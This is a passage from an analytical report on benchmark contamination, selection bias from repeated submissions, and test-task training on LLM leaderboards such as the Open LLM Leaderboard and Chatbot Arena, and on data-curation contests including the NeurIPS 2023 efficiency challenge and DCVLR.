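| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
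| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |
| Average | 72.05 | 72.25 | +0.21 |

The defence is partly convincing, because leaked WinoGrande sentences can't have supplied the answers to ARC's science questions. Practice in choosing between two options may have helped with other multiple-choice tests. But the average rose by only a fifth of a point, and the score fell in mathematics, the only test that requires a written answer. The table also doesn't justify keeping Turdus in the ranking, because the official average included WinoGrande.

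Other developers were soon merging Turdus and Garrulus into their own models. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7-billion-parameter model ranked above the merge NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. The list included a merge made with Garrulus and another made from that merge. Most of this was easy to find because the developers had named the models they had merged. SaylorTwift flagged the models on the list.

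The case of una-xaberius-34b-v1beta is less clear. Its developer, fblgit, lists four training datasets in *una-xaberius-34b-v1beta*, including Open-Platypus and the cleaned version of UltraFeedback. In *Can't find in the open-llm-leaderboard*, RundongLi asked where the model had gone and was told it had been flagged for contamination. The person replying, apparently fblgit, questioned whether the flag was legitimate and asked why other models with the same contaminated parent had not been flagged. The list of datasets can't show whether the model was contaminated, because Lee and colleagues had searched Open-Platypus for questions from the first four tests but not from GSM8K or WinoGrande, and a parent model may also introduce leaked questions.

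Models were treated unevenly partly because the process was manual. In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, CoreyMorris asked for a public list of contaminated models. The staff replied that they would not automate flagging, because people could use it against competitors. Testing every model was also impractical, since the usual detector needs token probabilities that the leaderboard had not saved.

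Users sometimes alleged contamination on bad evidence. One argued that Marcoroni-7B-v3 must be contaminated because it scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it was tuned from, which the user called "simply not possible". Yet Kim and colleagues had gained 15 points on that test through ordinary instruction tuning. A 5-point gain is more surprising for Marcoroni, because it started from a model that others had already tuned, but it doesn't prove contamination.

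### The best of many submissions

A developer can climb a ranking without any leaked questions by submitting many versions of a model. Some will do well purely by chance, as Reiter (2025) points out about another leaderboard.

Suppose $k$ models are equally good, with true score $\mu$, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best one is

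$$E[\text{best of } k] = \mu + c_k \sigma,$$

where $c_k$ grows slowly with $k$. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

The noise comes from the limited number of questions. ARC-Challenge has 1,172, and a model that would answer 71 percent of all such questions correctly has a sampling error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{1{,}172}} \approx 0.0133,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 20 such models will therefore score about 73.5 percent on average, and the best of 100 about 74.3. On new questions, the winner would be expected to fall back to 71.

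This overstates the problem for closely related models, because all models on the leaderboard answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions would lower all their scores together. The noise in the gap between two models depends on how many questions only one of them gets right. Suppose that two equally good variants differ in this way on 10 percent of the questions, or about 117. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{117} \approx 10.8$ questions, or 0.92 points. If their errors were unrelated, it would be 1.87 points. Dividing 0.92 by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the noise specific to each variant, about 0.65 points.

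| Models submitted | Expected excess in units of σ | Unrelated errors (points) | Close variants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

By the same calculation, Turdus's gain of 1.96 points on ARC is a little more than two standard deviations. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned test, but less so for the largest gain among five.

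An average over four tests is less noisy than the ARC score alone, because HellaSwag and MMLU each have more than 10,000 questions. The noise in the average is at most about 0.6 points for models with unrelated errors. Even if it is half that for close variants, the best of 20 variants would gain about half a point by chance, well over the 0.18 points by which a Platypus merge took first place.

Submitting the same weights twice gains nothing, since the questions and settings are fixed. But merging existing models produces new weights without training, and the leaderboard's users submitted many variants at once. In the 2024 version, Hugging Face let logged-in users vote on which models to test first and gave priority to a hand-picked list. Both measures saved computing time and made it harder to enter many variants, but neither corrected the scores of the variants that were tested.

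To pick the best of 20 models without inflating its score, a developer can choose the model using one set of questions and report its score on another, but the leaderboard had no second set.

### Practising for the test

GSM8K comes with 7,473 training problems, written in the same way as the test problems and published so that people could train on them. Training on them does not expose a model to any test questions, but it does prepare the model for this benchmark, and other models may not have had the same preparation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text because popular tests use them.

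They compared more than 50 base models released before and after November 2023. With equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, and their lead on GSM8K was more than twice as large. Developers may have learned to pretrain better models, or the newer models may have been trained on more material resembling the tests.

To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with worked answers for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared.

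The researchers tested this explanation on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. These two tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, so a model doesn't have to answer with a letter. The newer models had no clear lead under this scoring. A lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, and disappeared after the practice questions. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU was evidently skill at answering lettered questions.

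It is hard to call such practice cheating. A model trained on arithmetic problems gets better at new problems of the same kind, which is useful to a school that wants a model to solve them. But if only one of two models has had this practice, we can't tell from their scores which had the better pretraining, or whose 1,000 examples were better chosen. The gain may also be narrow, as it seemed to be for the reworded MuSR questions.

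Raghavendra and colleagues tested models on mathematics, and Gudibande and colleagues tested them on factual questions. In each comparison, only one model had been trained for the test. A fairer trial of curation would further train both models for the test in the same way before comparing them.

Giving every model equal practice before testing has its own drawbacks. It requires a separate training run for each model, and outsiders can't apply it to closed models because they don't have the weights. Training on a hundred thousand practice questions could also hide a real difference made by a thousand curated examples. And the result shows what a model can do after further training, while someone who downloads a chat model wants to know how it behaves as it is.

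### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak, because visitors write their own prompts before they vote. It was the first ranking burtenshaw recommended when the Open LLM Leaderboard closed. Within weeks of the closure, it was in a dispute about repeated submission.

The first complaint concerned one model, Llama 4, which Meta released in early April 2025. Its high-ranking Arena entry turned out to be a version customised to appeal to human raters. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from Arena's operators, who wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the version that people could download and tightened their rules.

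At the end of that month, Singh and colleagues, from institutions including Cohere Labs, the Allen Institute for AI, Princeton and Stanford (Willison, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025), published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They reported that a handful of companies could privately test several variants, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The Arena also showed visitors closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer closed models.

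The operators disputed several of the paper's claims. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argues that the bias from choosing the best variant disappears quickly because visitors keep voting on the chosen model after its release. LMArena also promises to label retired models clearly. If a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena will mark the chosen model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

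The argument about fresh votes is only partly right. Suppose 27 equally good variants each have a true win rate of 50 percent, and each receives 2,000 votes without ties. The sampling error is $\sqrt{0.25/2{,}000}$, or 1.1 points, and the best of the 27 can be expected to score about twice that above its true rate, or 52.2 percent. Another 2,000 votes at the true rate would lower its running total to about 51.1 percent, and 18,000 would lower it to 50.2. The first 2,000 new votes therefore remove only half of the excess, unless the operators also discard the earlier votes. A company that tests ten variants stays below the threshold for the label and can still expect to gain 1.7 points.

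Private testing also gives a company an advantage that fresh votes can't remove. If the 27 variants really differ, the company learns which style visitors prefer and releases the variant that has it, so its higher score reflects a real preference. A company with one attempt can't do this. The advantage is closer to practising for the test than to luck, and the customised Llama 4 shows how much a model prepared this way can differ from the one users receive.

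### Rankings of open models in 2026

No single table has replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard. In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced a separate ranking for each benchmark on its site. Developers store their models' scores alongside the weights, and the site collects the scores automatically. According to *Community Evals* (2026), anyone else can propose a score for any model, and the score appears with a "community" label even before the developer accepts it. The first benchmarks included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The post describes older benchmarks as saturated, with scores above 91 percent on MMLU and above 94 percent on GSM8K.

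Labels show where a score came from. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a "verified" badge means the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with a standard testing program, and a "source" badge links to the logs or paper behind a score. Each benchmark publishes its exact settings, which addresses the problem of MMLU's three scoring programs, and the site keeps a dated history of every change. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes how readers can limit a ranking to models below a certain size, so a 7-billion-parameter fine-tune need not be ranked against models a hundred times larger. A combined file of scores includes AIME 2026, a competition too recent for older models to have memorised.

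These safeguards protect mainly against invented scores and undisclosed settings. A verified score can still come from a model that was trained on the test, and the company concedes that the system won't prevent this. Repeated submission may be easier than before, since a developer can evaluate 20 variants privately and upload only the best. Developers can also hide scores that other people have submitted for their models.

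## The NeurIPS 2023 efficiency challenge: small budgets and hidden tasks

The LLM Efficiency Challenge, part of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, ran from July to October 2023. Anyone could enter by fine-tuning an open base model for up to 24 hours on one graphics processor. The organisers scored the entries on public tasks and then on tasks they had kept secret, a second check that the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked. The leading teams worked mostly on their data, and the organisers concluded that data curation is essential. But the teams also differed in base model and training, so later contests in which entrants submit only data are a better test of that conclusion.

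### Rules and tasks

Entrants picked a base model from an approved list that included Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. They could train on open datasets or on text written by an approved base model, but not on ChatGPT output. One track used an Nvidia 4090 with 24 gigabytes of memory and the other an A100 with 40. Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition*, count 182 registered teams and 225 submissions. Most top entries trained for 15 to 20 hours. At the rental prices the organisers cite, 20 hours cost about $7 on a 4090 and $20 on an A100.

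*LLM efficiency challenge*, the organisers' slides (Yang and Saroufim), lists six public tasks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, BIG-bench (a varied collection of reasoning tasks), BBQ (which tests for social bias) and CNN/DailyMail (news summaries). Entrants learned what the four hidden tasks were only after submissions closed. These were MATH, ETHICS (moral judgements), SAMSum (summaries of chats) and Corr2cause (which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations).

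Each entry also had a time limit of 300 minutes for 600 public questions and 600 minutes for 5,000 hidden ones, and unanswered questions scored zero. About 30 percent of submissions ran out of time.

### Scoring against the other entries

The contest used "win rate" in a different sense from AlpacaEval. An entry's mean win rate on a task, $w_i$, is the share of other entries it outscores, averaged over the task's metrics. The score for $n$ tasks is the geometric mean,

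$$\text{score} = (w_1 \times w_2 \times \dots \times w_n)^{1/n},$$

which punishes uneven results. An entry that beats half the field on each of two tasks scores $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$. One that beats 90 percent of the field on one task and 10 percent on the other has the same ordinary average but scores only $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$.

Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh (2024), in *Birbal*, give the win rates of the top three entries in the 4090 track, which their own model won:

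| Entry | Base model | SAMSum | Corr2cause | MATH | ETHICS | Hidden score | Public score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birbal | Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Second place | Qwen-14B | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Third place | Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Birbal's hidden score is $(0.38 \times 0.87 \times 0.75 \times 0.55)^{1/4} \approx 0.61$. Hidden tasks carried two-thirds of the weight, so its final score is

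$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.52 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.61 = 0.58.$$

The second-placed entry would have beaten Birbal if only the public tasks had counted. Jindal and colleagues report that Birbal led by more than 35 percent, but this is a ratio of final scores and a poor measure of accuracy. On MATH, for example, Birbal solved 12 percent of problems and the runner-up 7 percent.

### Birbal: 200,000 examples

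Jindal and colleagues chose Mistral-7B over the larger Qwen-14B partly so that they could train on more examples in the time allowed. Their dataset contained about 200,000 examples, eight times as many as Open-Platypus. Half came from Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, and 50,000 came from MathInstruct. They added 25,000 from Open-Platypus, 30,000 from the training sets of three other benchmarks, and all 1,000 LIMA examples (half a percent of the total).

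They cut Natural Instructions to 463 tasks, then tested the base model on each. They discarded short-answer tasks that looked too hard to learn and took more examples from the remaining short-answer tasks on which the model did poorly. For tasks with longer answers, they sampled 40 percent of the examples on which the model's answer shared few words with the reference, and 10 percent of the rest. LIMO and s1 later used stricter filters based on the same idea, that a model learns more from problems it can't yet solve.

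Training took 16 hours. The group used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen base weights at 4 bits each. Their adapter had rank 128, compared with 16 for Platypus.

They also entered versions trained on about 400,000 examples with two passes over the data and about 700,000 with one pass, instead of three. All three versions therefore processed between 600,000 and 800,000 examples, counting repeats. The table shows accuracy in percent. The ETHICS figures are averages over its five parts.

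| Test | Stage | Base model | 200,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Public | 64 | 63 | 62 | 62 |
| TruthfulQA | Public | 56 | 59 | 41 | 46 |
| BIG-bench | Public | 29 | 33 | 38 | 37 |
| GSM8K | Public | 33 | 44 | 61 | 56 |
| BBQ | Public | 80 | 74 | 67 | 64 |
| Corr2cause | Hidden | 46 | 61 | 55 | 56 |
| MATH | Hidden | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ETHICS | Hidden | 63 | 67 | 65 | 65 |

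Jindal and colleagues write that performance on the hidden tasks improved with more data. They base this on how often each version had the best result across 22 hidden metrics, including robustness and bias. But in accuracy, the smallest set did best or tied for best on all three hidden tests in the table. This accuracy result is the contest's best evidence for "less is more", since the base model and training method stayed the same. The comparison doesn't isolate size, though, because the larger sets also had a different mixture and fewer repetitions.

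### Two entries on the larger processor

A team from 百分点科技 (Percent Technology), a Chinese data company, won the A100 track with Qwen-14B. Its slides describe a rank-8 LoRA adapter on two attention matrices per layer, trained for one pass over the data. The team started with a mixture that included machine-written datasets such as Alpaca-GPT4, but later removed all of those datasets and added human-written material, including ten copies of LIMA. According to the slides, scores for summaries and TruthfulQA then improved.

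The size of the winning dataset is unclear. The slides give 24,000 examples, while Xebia's *Winning Recipe for Finetuning LLMs*, by a participant who met the winners, gives 247,000. The smaller figure is hard to reconcile with the team's list of sources. Dolly, ten copies of LIMA and a tenth of CNN/DailyMail's roughly 287,000 training articles already make about 54,000 examples, and the team says it kept 67 percent of the full set. The win therefore can't support either side of the argument about quantity.

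*The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* describes fine-tuning a much larger model, Llama 2 70B. Its weights would take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but they take 35 at 4 bits, which just fits on an A100. To save more memory, the nextAI team used an adapter of rank 4, with about 17 million trainable parameters. Their largest data source was Open-Platypus, which had about 21,000 examples after they removed its machine-written questions. They added Dolly, LIMA and datasets for code, dialogue and summaries, for a total of roughly 50,000 examples.

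The nextAI team compared several data mixtures on the public tasks, but the tests were too small to tell the mixtures apart. Compared with filtered Open-Platypus alone, the final mixture raised MMLU from 70 to 73 percent and TruthfulQA from 74 to 76, and lowered BBQ from 92 to 90. Each test had 50 questions, so the changes on TruthfulQA and BBQ amount to one question each. Training for a second pass on one mixture, with nothing else changed, lowered TruthfulQA from 76 to 54 percent.

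Their entry ranked 7th of 33 teams on the public tasks and 11th of 17 on the hidden ones. The team blames the lower rank on some hidden metrics that came back empty, though the drop could also reflect overfitting.

### Public scores did not predict hidden ones

Saroufim and colleagues found almost no correlation between entries' public and hidden scores (−0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track). Birbal rose from 20th place on the public tasks to first on the hidden ones, while some entries that had done well on the public tasks scored near chance on hidden ones. The organisers suggest that entrants had overfitted to the public tasks or that the two sets of tasks measured different skills, though their abstract mentions only "significant overfitting".

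Two features of the contest would have weakened the correlation even without overfitting. Only entries with good public scores reached the hidden stage, and small differences in public score predict less among entries that are all fairly good. The public scores were also noisy, because with about 100 questions per task, an accuracy of 60 percent has a sampling error of nearly 5 points. Whatever the cause, the result is a strong reason not to choose a model based on a few points on a public ranking.

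The A100 winner does not fit the overfitting explanation well, because it won with training data that drew on five of the six public benchmarks, all except BBQ. TruthfulQA has no separate training set, so those examples probably came from the test itself, although the organisers re-ran the finalists' code and reported no cheating. Jindal and colleagues, by contrast, left out MMLU data because they believed the rules barred it.

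Keeping the tasks secret also did not keep their questions out of the training data, because all four came from published benchmarks. Birbal trained on examples from Open-Platypus and MathInstruct, both of which probably contain MATH test problems, and its MATH accuracy rose from 2 to 12 percent. Nobody has measured how much of that gain came from leaked problems. A secret test makes deliberate preparation harder, but it also prevents honest entrants from checking their training data for its questions.

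Saroufim and colleagues credit data curation because the top teams used standard software and spent their time on datasets. But those teams had also started by choosing highly ranked base models, and the contest had no entry trained on a random data mixture for comparison. The closest comparison is between Birbal and the third-placed entry, which both used Mistral-7B on the same processor. Birbal scored 0.61 on the hidden tasks and the other entry scored 0.47, but their training settings may have differed as well as their data.

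### Contests that fix the model

BetterMixture, a contest that Zhao and Fang (2024) describe in *Technical Report*, came closer to isolating the effect of data. Every entrant fine-tuned Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese base model, with LoRA on at most 10 million tokens from the same 20 datasets. A score of 1 meant no change from the base model. In the preliminary round, random selection scored 1.342. Zhao and Fang, who finished third, scored 1.431 using filters, the difficulty ratio and a diversity check, and 1.443 after reordering the examples. Random selection therefore achieved about three-quarters of their total gain. The final round used undisclosed tests, but Zhao and Fang report no random baseline for it.

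In DCVLR, a NeurIPS 2025 contest on reasoning about images, teams submitted up to 10,000 examples and the organisers did all the training. *DCVLR Competition Results* (Elachqar, 2025) reports that 59 teams registered and that the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, scored 38.83 percent. Of the eight teams on the final leaderboard, four had datasets that made the model worse, in one case by 18 points. The winner reached 46.12 percent. NeurIPS's *DCVLR* describes an earlier plan to give every team the same pool of a million image-text pairs, but the final rules let teams use any source, so choosing a source mattered as much as choosing examples from it.

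The winning team submitted 1,000 examples, mostly from a dataset called Walton. Afterwards they trained the same model on other selections from Walton, and the results, reported in *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (Shin, Buriek and colleagues, 2026), show how much the source mattered. The scores are percentages.

| Training set | Examples | Overall accuracy |
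|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.4 |
| Winning submission | 1,000 | 46.0 |
| Random from Walton | 1,000 | 47.5 |
| Easy problems | 1,000 | 44.0 |
| Problems the model solved in at most 8 of 16 attempts | 1,000 | 49.1 |
| Random from Walton | 10,000 | 46.7 |

The winning set scored below the average random draw from its main source. Filtering by difficulty added only 1.6 points to the 9.1 gained by training on random Walton examples. Using ten times as many examples brought no improvement, but the number of training steps was fixed, so the experiment didn't test longer training on the larger set.

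The improvement was also narrow. One test, on tables and text from academic papers, supplied nearly half of the 16,640 questions, and entrants knew about it in advance. Accuracy on it rose from 56.8 to 74.5 percent. That alone would have raised overall accuracy by 8.4 points, more than the submission's total gain of 7.6. The organisers had held back six sets of physics questions until the end. The model answered about 123 of those 1,297 questions correctly both before and after training, based on the accuracies Shin and colleagues report.

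Permanent benchmarks now use similar designs. *DataComp-LM* (2024) fixes the training recipe for pretraining, and *OpenDataArena* (2025) fixes it for fine-tuning, with more than 120 public datasets and 600 training runs. The datasets in *OpenDataArena* differ in size as well as content, so its rankings don't separate quality from quantity. *PostTrainBench* (2026) is closer to the 2023 contest. It gives AI agents ten hours on one processor to improve a base model, but the agents choose the training method as well as the data.

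Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, held everything constant except the choice of data. AI agents selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. The agents had ten attempts and saw the test scores after each one.

| Training set | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.8 |
| Random | 10,000 | 31.9 |
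| LESS | 10,000 | 33.6 |
| Claude Code, free choice of method | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, told to adapt published methods | 10,000 | 34.0 |
| Random | 200,000 | 34.0 |
| Full pool | 665,000 | 37.1 |

On these tests, 10,000 well-chosen examples worked about as well as 200,000 random ones. Part of the agents' lead is luck, because their figures are the best of ten attempts, measured on the same tests that guided the search. The best of ten random draws scored 32.5, or 0.6 above the random average. The best single selection scored 34.9 and came from an agent that kept high-loss examples but discarded the most extreme ones as probable errors. Training on the full pool still scored 2.2 points higher.
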